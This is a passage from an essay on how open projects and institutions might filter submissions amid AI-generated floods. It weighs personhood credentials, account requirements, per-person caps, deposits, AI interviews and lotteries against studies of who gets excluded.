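The effect also depends on who checks the credential. If GitHub checked it, each person would have one account there, and maintainers could still notice, as Ruiz did, that a contributor had dozens of pull requests open elsewhere. But a ban by GitHub would shut that person out of every project it hosts. If each project did its own checks, a ban would apply only to that project, but maintainers could no longer connect a person's activity across projects.

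A credential does not show whether the work is good or whether a person wrote it. The holder can let an AI agent use the account, so a maintainer who wants to know whether anyone understands a change still has to ask. Adler and colleagues see a benefit in open delegation, because a website would know that a real person is behind the agent and could lose access if the agent misbehaves. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) likewise lets people's programs act for them, within the same limits as the people.

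Holders can also rent out their credentials. Porcelli cites research on Idena, a system that verified people with online tests that everyone took at the same time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and many of the real people behind those accounts received, at best, a payment for access to their keys.

A per-person limit still makes it more expensive to submit pull requests in bulk. Suppose renting a credential costs $25 and a project allows each person two open pull requests. Keeping 200 open would cost $2,500, which is too much for most people who only want to improve their CVs. But an attacker who wants to slip in a single backdoor would need only one credential, for $25.

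### Passports, irises and parties

The simplest way to issue credentials is to rely on existing government documents. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, so an issuer can check one without judging a photograph that AI could fake. The issuer needn't be a government. A nonprofit could accept passports from many countries, although it would have to deal with people who hold two. Enrolling might take a few minutes for someone with a passport and a recent phone, but someone without documents can't enrol.

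Biometric systems can work without documents. The best known is World ID, from a project called World. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises, and the system checks whether anyone has already enrolled with the same irises. Nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, so Adler and colleagues see wide coverage as an advantage of biometrics.

The check for duplicates can itself exclude people. If f is the chance that two different people's scans match by mistake and N is the number of people already enrolled, a new applicant's chance of a false match is

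1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

Suppose f is one in a billion. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly reject about 1.8% of honest newcomers as duplicates. With a billion enrolled, it would reject 63%. The error rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a system that covers the world must be far more accurate than one that unlocks a phone. People wrongly rejected as duplicates may also find it hard to prove the mistake, because the system is designed not to record who anyone is.

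World also has to check later that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled. According to *BioBind* (2026), World's Face Auth feature compares faces on the user's phone. A separate draft design would compare them in a protected part of a cloud server. This could make credentials harder to hand to somebody else, but users would have to trust the server with raw images of their faces.

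Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, prefers a method that requires neither documents nor biometrics. People gather for a "pseudonym party", and at a fixed time the organizers close the entrances. Everyone then leaves one at a time, and an organizer scans each person's single digital token. Anyone can watch, film and compare the number of people with the published list of tokens. Nobody gives a name, and people can wear masks. The method relies on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once, so parties in different cities have to close their entrances at the same moment.

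The tokens expire at the next party, which might be a week or a year later. Anyone who is at work, ill or in prison on the day of a party gets no token, and a party held at noon in one country falls in the middle of the night in another. Ford suggests varying the times and letting some workers use location tracking to prove that they weren't at any party. A programmer who has just fixed one bug is unlikely to wait three months for a token. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019) adds the legal objection that most countries restrict public gatherings or masks.

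Issuers can also use a web of trust, but then newcomers again need contacts, and a person with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

### What people can get in 2026

World says it has verified about 18 million people, Porcelli reports, up from 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Its identity app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Someone can therefore install the app in a country where they have no practical way to get the credential.

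World has been adding uses quickly. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports new tools for banks and for checking who is behind an AI agent. In the same month, World began offering all of Zoom's business customers a way for people on video calls to prove they aren't deepfakes. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World will also put Orbs in clients' offices.

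Several governments have acted against World over how it collects data. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop scanning people in March 2024. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for iris scans, on the grounds that people might not consent freely if paid, especially if they badly need money. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had collected biometric data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data. Adler and colleagues note that governments had lifted some earlier restrictions. These actions protect residents' data, but while a ban lasts, residents can't enrol locally, and a website that accepted only World ID would shut most of them out.

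*Personhood credentials* had three lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded World. The paper discloses the connection and says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

The European Union requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet holds a state-issued record unique to the person within that country. In principle, this record is a good basis for a personhood credential, but Porcelli shows that the wallets don't yet meet either of Adler and colleagues' requirements.

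The first gap is in the limit per person. Wallets must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each website, but users can hold several at one website and delete them, so a banned spammer could create a new one. The second gap is in privacy, because a person who presents the official record in the ordinary way can be recognizable from one website to the next. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this, but the EU's model wallet app doesn't turn them on.

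Websites also have to register before they can request anything from wallets, which may be too much trouble for a small volunteer project. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check people's wallets and give each person a fixed number of anonymous tokens to spend at websites. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognize them later. But until wallets limit pseudonyms, people could come back for more tokens, and a website could not block a particular visitor.

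### Who goes without

About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. That is down from 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017. Many are children whose births nobody registered, so the number of adults who might otherwise send code or papers to a stranger is much smaller. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) finds that women are more likely than men to lack identification.

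A larger group has documents that don't work online. UNESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* says that 2.9 billion people lack a digital ID for remote transactions and that exclusion falls most heavily on women, people in rural areas and the less educated. An older edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* counted at least 1.1 billion people with no digital record of their identity. An issuer that accepted paper documents in person could reach many of these people, but it would need offices and staff near them.

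Biometric readers fail more often for some people than for others. Fingerprints wear down with age and manual work. One interviewee in Ide and Sharma's *Personhood Credentials* (2025) had a father whose prints had blurred after years in construction. Iris scans avoid that problem, but cataracts and other eye conditions can interfere with them. Adler and colleagues warn that accuracy can also differ between demographic groups. Distance is also an obstacle. An interviewee on the American west coast said traveling to an Orb was "not practical for me", and someone in a small town in a poorer country would probably have to go much farther.

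Wallets and identity apps also require a suitable phone. Porcelli accepts that the European system would exclude people who lack one or live outside the EU. An open source project that accepted only the European wallet would turn away a programmer in Lagos even if she had plenty of identity documents. Refugees may have left their papers behind, and migrants may lose a credential when their residence status changes. Adler and colleagues want issuers to plan for such changes and note that the fear of losing access can itself be a burden.

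Some people could get a credential but would be afraid to ask. A government that issues credentials could refuse them to its opponents, and Porcelli's European design would let a state stop a person's supply of tokens by canceling the official record. A dissident would have to approach the issuer even if using the credential afterwards were perfectly private. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (2025) found through interviews in Britain that fear of repercussions was one of three main concerns about giving personal data to health, housing and energy services. Some interviewees described their ethnicity only in broad terms to protect themselves. Those services ask for much more than a personhood credential would reveal, but cryptography may not reassure somebody who distrusts the office that issues the credential.

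Others may refuse because they dislike showing identification. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites a British poll in which large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app. More people might accept a personhood credential that hid everything else about them, if they trusted it to do so.

### When Jharkhand required proof of identity

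India's Aadhaar system links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints and irises and has enrolled more than a billion people. Aadhaar identifies its holders, so it isn't a personhood credential, but it shows what can happen to eligible people when an institution starts to require proof of identity. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies its use in Jharkhand, a state that provides subsidized food to poor households.

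The state first required people to authenticate at the ration shop, starting in randomly chosen areas. This alone did not reduce grain theft, and people who had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less than before. The state then began calculating each shop's supplies from its electronic records. Corruption fell, but legitimate recipients also got less, and 1.5 to 2 million of them lost their benefits at some point during the reforms.

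The government also deleted ration cards during its drive to link them to Aadhaar. IndiaSpend's *In India's Second Poorest State, Govt Efforts To Curb Hunger Are Failing* recounts 2017 media reports that an 11-year-old starved to death after the child's family went six months without rations. Investigators found that the government had deleted the family's card.

A volunteer project owes strangers much less than a state owes its poor, and nobody starves when it closes a pull request, but its reviewers could easily misjudge their results in the same way as Jharkhand's officials. The officials could see from their own records how much less grain they were sending out, but household surveys were needed to find how much of the reduction came from eligible people. A project that requires a credential will notice the drop in junk within days, but it will have no record of the good contributions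 that people never sent.

Biometric checks don't always have this effect. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar have also reviewed their earlier study in Andhra Pradesh, where the state used biometric smartcards to pay wages and pensions. Payments became faster and less corrupt without any loss of access, and officials could still pay people who had no card. The first of the review's five recommendations is to build in safeguards.

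### Power over the credential

Whoever issues the only accepted credential can decide who takes part online. One of Ide and Sharma's interviewees worried that a small group of issuers would gain power "that can be abused later". Most of the 23 people they interviewed trusted governments more than companies or nonprofits to issue credentials. But one didn't want a government credential for social media, because it would add another layer of surveillance.

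Adler and colleagues share these worries and propose having several issuers, so that someone who distrusts one can go to another. This weakens the limit on each person. If a website accepts credentials from several issuers, then

accounts per person ≤ sum of the issuers' limits.

If three issuers each give a person one credential, that person can open three accounts and still has two after one is banned. Adler and colleagues consider this acceptable because three is still far fewer than a hundred. But a Berlin resident with a passport might get all three credentials, while a refugee living nearby might get one or none. A second issuer helps people excluded by the first only if websites accept it and its requirements are different, since issuers that all ask for a passport exclude the same people.

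Critics also fear that an optional credential will become compulsory. LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026) describes how Aadhaar began as a voluntary way to get welfare and became a "near-mandatory gateway" to most public services. It reports that people in rural and tribal areas are still being excluded, and that faulty equipment and poor complaint procedures make the problem worse. A worker whose employer has installed an Orb in the office may likewise find it hard to refuse a scan.

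Proponents reply that laws and websites can limit how credentials are used. Adler and colleagues suggest requiring them only for extra features and keeping the basic service open to everyone. They also mention an Indian Supreme Court ruling that banks may not insist on Aadhaar to open an account. EU law makes the wallet voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. Such rules help, but LibTech India's findings date from years after the ruling, so legal limits alone have not kept Aadhaar optional in practice.

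Websites could also ask for more than they need. Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest site might falsely tell users they must upload an ID card to renew their credential. In *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), 1,024 people decided whether to give websites the credentials the sites requested, some with an assistant that showed expert advice or other users' opinions. These participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and two-thirds of Ide and Sharma's interviewees had graduate degrees. Such studies can improve wallets for people who are already comfortable online, but they reveal little about people without a phone or documents.

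The remaining safeguard is to give people without a credential another way to submit work, but this takes reviewers' time. Suppose 50 genuine newcomers without a credential each submit once, and half of their submissions are good. If spammers use the same route to avoid the limit and send 950 generated submissions, only 25 of the 1,000 will be good. That is 2.5%, well below the 10% at which a reviewer in the earlier example would bother to read them. To keep this route open, a project would have to limit submissions there too, without knowing which senders are the same person.

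## What is lost when anonymous and first-time contributors are turned away

The case for spending reviewers' time on people without a credential depends on what they would contribute. Most restrictions leave no record of this. But wikis, websites that visitors can edit, were restricting strangers long before ChatGPT, and their public edit histories let researchers compare contributions before and after a restriction.

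### When 136 wikis began to require accounts

One of the mildest restrictions is to make people create an account, under any name they like, before they edit. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) compares each of 136 wikis with itself in the eight weeks before and after it introduced this requirement, adjusting for any existing trend. All the wikis were on Wikia, now called Fandom, which hosts volunteer-written sites about games, television shows and many other subjects.

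Hill and Shaw counted an edit as bad if another editor later reverted it, meaning undid it completely. On a typical wiki in the study, bad edits fell from 44 a week to 10, a drop of 77%. Good edits, those that nobody reverted, fell from 617 a week to 409, a drop of 34%. The requirement cut bad edits by a larger percentage, but the wiki lost 208 good edits to avoid 34 bad ones, or about six for each. Some of the 208 may have only added a comma, so Hill and Shaw also measured how much new text survived later revisions. That amount fell by 44%.

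The number of people making their first edit from an account rose by 22%, but this result depends on a few large wikis. The number fell on 73 wikis and rose on 60. Many people who had edited without an account apparently stopped instead of signing up.

People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer good edits. The amount of lasting text they added fell just as much, so having less vandalism to clean up doesn't explain the drop. Hill and Shaw think that strangers' edits, even poor ones, prompt regulars to improve a page. Part of the fall may come from how they defined the group, though. They counted people as established only if they had first edited from an account before the change, so the group stopped gaining members on the day of the change.

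The wikis' administrators requested or at least agreed to the requirement, possibly during an unusually bad spell of vandalism that would have passed anyway. Hill and Shaw had no comparable wikis that stayed open, and don't claim that other wikis would see the same effects.

### Two Wikipedias that blocked unregistered editing

Portuguese Wikipedia's editors voted to require accounts for editing from October 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* compares the next nine months with the same months a year earlier. Persian Wikipedia tried requiring accounts only for editing articles, for six months from October 2021. Its volunteers explained on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's task-tracking site, that they could no longer keep up with vandalism. *Measure impact of requiring login to edit articles on Persian Wikipedia* (2021),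 also on Phabricator, compares a week just before the change with a week two months later.

| | 136 Wikia wikis | Portuguese Wikipedia | Persian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits | −77% | −44% to −47% | −45% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | −34% | −1% to +6% | −19% |
| New accounts | +22%, uncertain | 0 to +26% | No real change |
| Blocks of users | Not measured | −76% to −86% | −51% |

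The Portuguese result is the best evidence that a mild restriction can save reviewers a lot of work with little harm. Of 19 editors who answered a survey, 14 supported the rule. One wrote that a message to a newcomer with an account was more likely to reach them, because many Brazilians get a new internet address each time they connect. The share of new editors who returned in their second month rose slightly. Requiring an account can therefore help reviewers teach newcomers, though it can also keep some of them out.

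Edits can hold steady and still be fewer than they would otherwise have been. In the first three months of the Portuguese rule, during the pandemic, activity across all Wikipedias was 13.5% higher than a year earlier, while good edits on the Portuguese site were flat. The foundation forecast what would have happened without the rule and found no statistical evidence of harm, but it advised against treating one wiki as decisive.

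Persian Wikipedia lost about 2.7 good edits for each revert it avoided when it stopped unregistered visitors from editing articles. That estimate comes from comparing only two weeks, and a volunteer noticed that reverts seemed to start falling before the restriction took effect. Unregistered visitors could still suggest changes on an article's discussion page, but few more did so than before, and the same volunteer concluded that they "just gave up on editing altogether".

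### Good newcomers who got in and then left

A community can also lose newcomers after letting them in. English Wikipedia's active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began a long decline. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) investigated whether the site's defenses against vandalism were partly to blame. As the site grew, volunteers had written programs that automatically revert obvious vandalism, and tools such as Huggle, which shows a person suspicious edits one at a time and lets them reject each with a click.

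Halfaker and colleagues recruited Wikipedia volunteers to help judge newcomers' first edits from 2001 to 2011 without seeing the dates. From 2006 on, the share of newcomers acting in good faith stayed at about four in five. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

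Good-faith newcomers were less likely to stay if somebody reverted their work, and even less likely if the revert was made with one of these tools or automatically by a program, though the estimate of this additional effect is imprecise. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, a revert made with a tool roughly halved the odds of staying, on top of the effect of the revert itself.

A lack of explanation may have contributed. On Wikipedia, someone whose edit is reverted is expected to raise it on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did this, people who had reverted them by hand replied more than half the time, while people who had used Huggle, a semi-automated tool, replied 7% of the time. Some newcomers tried to start a discussion with a fully automatic program, which never replied.

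Still, reverts alone can explain only a small part of the fall in survival. The share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted rose by 12.1 percentage points. If a quarter of these additional reverted newcomers would otherwise have stayed, and all of that quarter left, survival would have fallen by about 3 points, but it fell by 14. Deletions of newcomers' articles, which Halfaker and colleagues counted separately, may explain some of the rest. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported that editor numbers on seven other large Wikipedias rose and fell in a similar way. Either those communities tightened their defenses at about the same time or something else was also driving people away.

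Newcomers who stayed on Wikipedia had trouble changing its rules. Editors adopted 12% of proposed policies in 2005 and about 7.5% from 2007 on, when far fewer were proposed. Newer editors were also more likely than experienced ones to have their changes to existing policies reverted. A strict rule may therefore outlast the emergency that led to it, because the newcomers it burdens most have the least say in changing it.

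### Whom anonymity protects

People who edited Wikipedia without an account were not fully anonymous at the time of these studies. Wikipedia published their IP addresses, which identify internet connections (The Signpost, 2021). An account under an invented name hid more from other readers.

Some people need stronger protection, for example because their government watches what citizens read and write, or because they want to edit an article on religion or politics without their employer finding out. Tor, a free network run by volunteers, hides their location from a website by connecting them through a chain of other computers. But Wikipedia blocks edits through Tor because vandals can use it too, and it limits edits through VPNs, which hide a user's address in a simpler way. When Iran blocked Persian Wikipedia's main site, people could get around the block with a VPN but then couldn't edit,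 according to NetBlocks, which monitors internet shutdowns. Other people want to hide from fellow contributors. One editor who opposed the Portuguese rule argued that bullying on the site gave some people good reason to contribute without an account.

*Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) examines 11,363 edits that Tor users managed to make between 2007 and 2018 despite Wikipedia's block on Tor. The researchers compared these with equal numbers of edits from the same months by three other groups. They also judged about 850 edits from each group by hand, without seeing who had made them.

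| Who made the edit | Reverted | Judged damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 29.9% |
| Unregistered users on ordinary connections | 30.3% | 27.9% |
| New accounts making their first edit | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Account holders with earlier edits | 5.5% | 7.3% |

Raters who assessed the edits by hand found that Tor users did about as well as the other two groups of strangers, and that all three did much worse than experienced account holders. In every group except Tor users, Wikipedians reverted close to the same share of edits that the raters considered damaging. For Tor users, the share reverted was 11 percentage points higher than the share considered damaging.

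Edit wars, in which people repeatedly undo each other's changes, probably account for much of this gap. Tor users broke Wikipedia's limit on repeated reverts far more often than the others, and the raters saw each edit without the surrounding dispute. Suspicion may also explain some of the gap. Of the reverts of Tor users' edits that gave a reason, 7.6% cited something related to Tor use, such as the ban itself.

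The Tor users who got past Wikipedia's block may not be typical of those who would edit if Wikipedia lifted it. Most people whose edit is refused probably leave, while a banned user with a grudge or a determined activist may keep trying. After 2013 the block worked much better, and only 562 more edits got through in over four years. Tran and colleagues think the possible gains from letting Tor users contribute may exceed the harm, perhaps with a system that can ban an anonymous person without identifying them, as a personhood credential could.

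### When maintainers can see that a stranger is a woman

The experiments on blind review suggest that hiding one's identity can also protect against prejudice. In *Gender differences and bias in open source*, Terrell, Kofink and colleagues (2017) examined GitHub pull requests from 2010 to 2015. GitHub doesn't ask for users' gender, so they matched email addresses to public profiles on Google+, a former social network, and identified about 1.4 million users as men or women.

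Terrell and colleagues found that maintainers merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. Among outsiders, women still had a small advantage, 62.1% to 60.7%. Women's pull requests typically added more lines than men's, so they were not easier to accept because of their size. They were also slightly less likely to address a problem the project had already recorded.

The pattern reversed for outsiders whose gender was apparent from their profiles, and men had the higher acceptance rate. RealKM (2016), discussing an earlier version of the study, suggests that women in open source may be more competent than men on average but face discrimination when maintainers can tell that they are women. Maintainers may also rely more on first impressions of outsiders because they have no shared history with them.

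The study by Terrell and colleagues was observational, and people who choose a profile that hides their gender may differ in skill, experience or choice of project from those who don't. The researchers could identify the gender of only 35% of users with a listed email address, and they did not judge whether the refused code was good. Women who had given up before sending anything are missing from the data, and those who remained may have been unusually skilled. The study gives reason to suspect that maintainers treat some outsiders unfairly, but it can't show how many good pull requests are refused as a result.

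### Half the contributors and 2% of the commits

The immediate loss of code from shutting out strangers is probably small. In *More Common Than You Think*, Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa examined 275 popular GitHub projects and defined casual contributors as people who had made only one commit. They made up almost half of all contributors but only 1.73% of commits. In a sample of 384 of their commits, 30% fixed bugs, 29% corrected spelling or grammar and 19% added features. Casual contributors' share of commits was 0.01% in the Ruby programming language's project, about 1% in Linux and 11.6% in Capistrano, a tool for installing software on servers.

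Bertoncello, Pinto and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pull Requests or Commits?* that some studies identify casual contributors by how many commits they made, while others use a different count. Pinto and colleagues' figures cover only work that projects accepted.

A more important problem is that the 1.73% excludes everyone who came back. Someone who made one commit in 2010 and two thousand more by 2015 is not a casual contributor by this definition, although nobody could have known that on the first day. A project that turns away first-time contributors loses their later commits as well as the first.

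The average contributor in Pinto and colleagues' data made about 28 commits, and the median was 2. If newcomers matched that average, a project would lose 28 commits for each one it turned away. This estimate is surely too high, because founders and paid staff made many of the commits and never had to get in as strangers. Still, nearly all the possible loss comes from a few people whom a project can't identify in advance. For example, if one newcomer in a hundred goes on to make 1,000 commits and the rest make one each, the newcomers average about 11 commits, and ten of those come from that one person.

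None of these studies measures how many long-term contributors began with a casual contribution. The closest evidence is from Wikipedia, where Halfaker and colleagues found that 25.6% of good-faith newcomers in early 2006 edited again after two months, compared with 11.7% a year later. But editing again after two months takes much less commitment than running a project, and the decline had several causes.

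### What still holds after the flood

Defenders of stricter gates can reply that all these figures come from a time when a stranger's contribution was usually worth having. On the typical wiki in Hill and Shaw's study, about 93% of edits survived. On GitHub, maintainers merged around 60% of outsiders' pull requests, well above the rate for one-time contributors in 2025. At the worst point, curl's security team could confirm fewer than 5% of reports.

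This matters a great deal for whether a gate is worthwhile. Let p again be the share of good contributions, c the cost of dealing with a bad one and v the value of a good one after the cost of reviewing it. If a gate stops 77% of bad contributions and 34% of good ones, as on the wikis, it pays when

c / v > 0.44 × p / (1 − p).

With p at 93%, a bad contribution has to do about six times as much harm as a good one does good to justify turning contributors away. With p at 50%, less than half as much harm is enough, and with p at 5%, about a fortieth. Hill and Shaw's advice that most communities should keep unregistered editing therefore doesn't apply to a project during a flood, and they acknowledge that the balance could change if bad contributions were harmful enough. Reverting vandalism takes a moment, while reviewing a plausible pull request can take hours.

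The 34% loss of good edits may carry over to AI-generated floods better than the 77% reduction in bad ones. Someone who wants to correct one mistake may still leave when they see a sign-up form, but an AI agent can fill it in. A requirement that used to stop most vandals may now stop few generated submissions while still turning away as many people. GitHub already requires an account to open a pull request, and that did not prevent the flood there.

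A newcomer who gets an automatic rejection with no explanation has the same reason to leave whether the other submissions in the queue are good or bad, so the evidence about refusals also has less to do with the average quality of submissions. An overwhelmed project may not have time to reply to everyone, but it could start with those who ask why it refused them.

Nobody has repeated Terrell and colleagues' comparison since AI-written code became common. If maintainers can infer less from the code, they may pay more attention to the name and photograph beside it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, practitioners said that for newcomers' AI-written pull requests, they looked more at how the person took part in the review than at the reputation on their profile. That would be a fairer test for strangers, but people who react to a name don't always know they are doing it.

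## Gates that do not depend on connections, compared

A reviewer can decide what to read first without knowing a stranger's friends or history. The institution can test the work, limit how much each person sends, charge a reading fee, question the sender or draw lots. Each method also shuts people out, though often different people than a vouching rule does.

### Letting the tests go first

Every pull request to curl goes through a large set of automated tests. They check, among other things, that the code still builds on several operating systems, follows basic style rules and passes the full test suite. Under curl's code review guide, maintainers wait for the tests to finish, then start by helping the submitter understand any failures. A stranger whose code fails can therefore still get some human help.

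The tests don't depend on who wrote the code, but they can fail good work. According to curl's testing notes, "flaky" tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change, especially on Windows. A newcomer who doesn't recognize a flaky test, as a regular contributor would, may conclude that the code is wrong and give up. Maintainers also tend to drop changes whose authors don't answer comments, according to curl's contribution guide. This is hard on somebody with one free evening a month.

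Tighter automated checks were the most popular measure in the survey by Afroz and colleagues, but they may be becoming less effective as a filter. A coding agent can run a project's tests and keep changing the code until it passes. Projects can respond with AI reviewers, which look for problems the tests miss. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched a set of these reviewers in November.

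Curl already uses AI reviewers. In *A human in control* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's founder writes that they often find a problem or two in a complicated change after the humans have run out of objections. When he wrote this in June, the AI reviewers still weren't good enough to replace human reviewers, who catch different mistakes and keep changes in line with the project's direction.

A check for bad work cannot help much when most of the work is good, as most of curl's security reports have been since the spring of 2026.

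### What reviewers look for in a newcomer

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners to rate ten signs that might make a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. The table gives the share who rated each sign highly or extremely influential.

| Sign | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Professional response to first feedback | 82.4% |
| Testing evidence beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Appropriate scope | 77.8% |
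| Response to failed tests or automated comments | 71.5% |
| Active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Stated intention to keep contributing | 21.3% |

A stranger can show the first four without knowing anybody. If they suspected that a newcomer had used AI to send a change and move on, 55.6% of respondents would ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before a review. Only 12.6% would close a pull request because it looked like unedited AI output.

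These are stated preferences, and people may describe themselves as more patient than they are at the end of a long queue. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which aggressively closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure in projects' written policies.

AI can also imitate some of the signs. Stenberg observes that producing a demonstration that triggers a security flaw used to be a very complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". The demonstration still helps, because a reviewer can run it, but it no longer shows that the reporter understands the flaw. Rahman and colleagues think a good response to feedback is hard to fake without understanding the change. That may be true of a person working alone, but an agent can read the comment, revise the code and write a courteous reply.

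Another drawback of the top-rated sign is that it appears only after a reviewer has read the work and commented, so a project can't use it to choose whom to read first. A project can use a contributor's response to failed tests for this, because a machine makes the first comment.

### Limits on each person

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began limiting applications on September 25, 2025. A principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, may submit up to six a year, excluding some categories such as training grants (Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*). The agency had noticed investigators submitting large numbers of applications, according to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. One had submitted more than 40 in a single round, Almeida (2026) writes in *NIH Just Capped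 Grant Applications at Six Per Year*.

A cap of six applications does not restrict most newcomers, because few of them have six projects ready. It mainly restricts people who run large laboratories or whose salaries depend on winning grants. But it also covers applications with several lead investigators, so a junior researcher could lose a senior partner who has already reached the cap.

The total number of applications has kept growing despite the cap, though it might have been higher without it. NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 round and already had more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round by September (NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, 2026). To cope, its committees are discussing 30% to 35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half.

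A cap like this one, or like the limits on open pull requests that Moraes and Wolf announced at GitHub, can't stop a flood that comes from many separate people. An online cap also needs something like a personhood credential to keep people from returning under other names.

Reviewers can also limit how much attention they give each contributor. ezyang, who has long helped outsiders contribute to the machine-learning library PyTorch, recommends giving each contributor one chance (*OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*). Anyone who wastes it must offer a signal that takes more effort before a reviewer reads their work again. Beginners are the most likely to waste their chance, and ezyang concedes that the rule "sucks" for them. ezyang also suggests that when a change is nearly right, the maintainer should have a coding agent finish it and credit the original author. The newcomer then gets a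 record of accepted work without a long exchange, but doesn't learn much.

### Deposits and fees

In May 2025, when junk reports were at their worst, Stenberg wished that curl could charge the senders for the time they wasted, in a post that Simon Willison quotes. A refundable deposit would charge only some of them. If D is the deposit and r is the sender's chance of getting it back, then

expected cost = D × (1 − r).

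With a $20 deposit, a careful contributor who has a 90% chance of a refund expects to lose $2 per submission. Someone sending generated junk, who has a 5% chance of a refund, expects to lose $19 per submission, or $1,900 on a hundred. The deposit can therefore work as a signal in Spence's sense.

That calculation treats $20 as the same burden for everybody. A student whose family lives on $10 a day would have to deposit two days' income, and may have no card that works abroad. A capable beginner who doubts their own work will also expect to lose more than a confident one. A deposit would have some of the drawbacks of the submission fees that Clarkesworld's editor rejected.

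The institution also has to decide who gets a refund. Returning money only for accepted work punishes honest mistakes and lets the institution profit from refusals. If it refunds anything sent in good faith, reviewers have to judge good faith, which AI has made harder. Little evidence exists on how deposits work in practice, so the case for them rests mostly on this kind of reasoning.

### Interviews by an AI

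Most employers don't have time to interview every stranger, but an AI system can talk to thousands of people at once. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested one with a company that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines, using 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs. Of these, 67,056 were eligible for random assignment to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

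The agent told applicants that it was an AI, followed the same guide as the human interviewers and adapted its follow-up questions to each applicant's answers. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, human recruiters reviewed the interview and test and made the decision.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, about one more offer for every hundred applicants. People in the AI group were 17% more likely to get a job that lasted at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel add in their 2026 version that the people hired were no less productive. The AI interviews covered more of the required topics on average, which may have given recruiters more information.

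When offered a choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI interviewer, and they had lower average test scores than those who chose a person. The share of surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and the agent had technical trouble in 7% of cases. An employer that offered no human alternative would lose some of these applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also warns that such interviews can reward a way of speaking unrelated to doing the job.

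eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person. An AI interviewer saves time on asking questions but can add to the time spent judging the answers. Jabarian thinks AI interviews are best suited to structured jobs with many applicants (Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*).

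The experiment compared two ways of interviewing people who had already passed a first screening, so it can't show how people whom employers reject from their written applications would have done, or whether an employer could stop relying on referrals. An open source project could have an AI interview strangers about their changes, but if the interview were in writing, the strangers' own AI agents could answer for them.

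### Drawing lots

A lottery gives every submission the same chance of being read. It needs no judgment, and a good contributor who loses can try again. If the chance is 20% each time, someone who enters five rounds has a 67% chance of being read at least once.

A lottery with no cap on submissions per person rewards volume. If each submission has a 20% chance of being reviewed, a person who sends one will probably not get a review, while a person who sends twenty has a 99% chance of getting at least one. The lottery therefore has to draw from a list of people rather than a list of submissions.

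New York City has used lotteries to allot places in its Summer Youth Employment Program, which gives people aged 14 to 24 about six weeks of paid work. Because winners were chosen at random, Gelber, Isen and Kessler could measure the program's effect in *The Effects of Youth Employment* by comparing them with losers. Winning a place raised employment the following year by only 1.2 percentage points, mainly because winners were more likely to join the program again. The lottery gave young people without contacts a first job, but that job alone did little to help them find another.

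### Vouches for people without contacts

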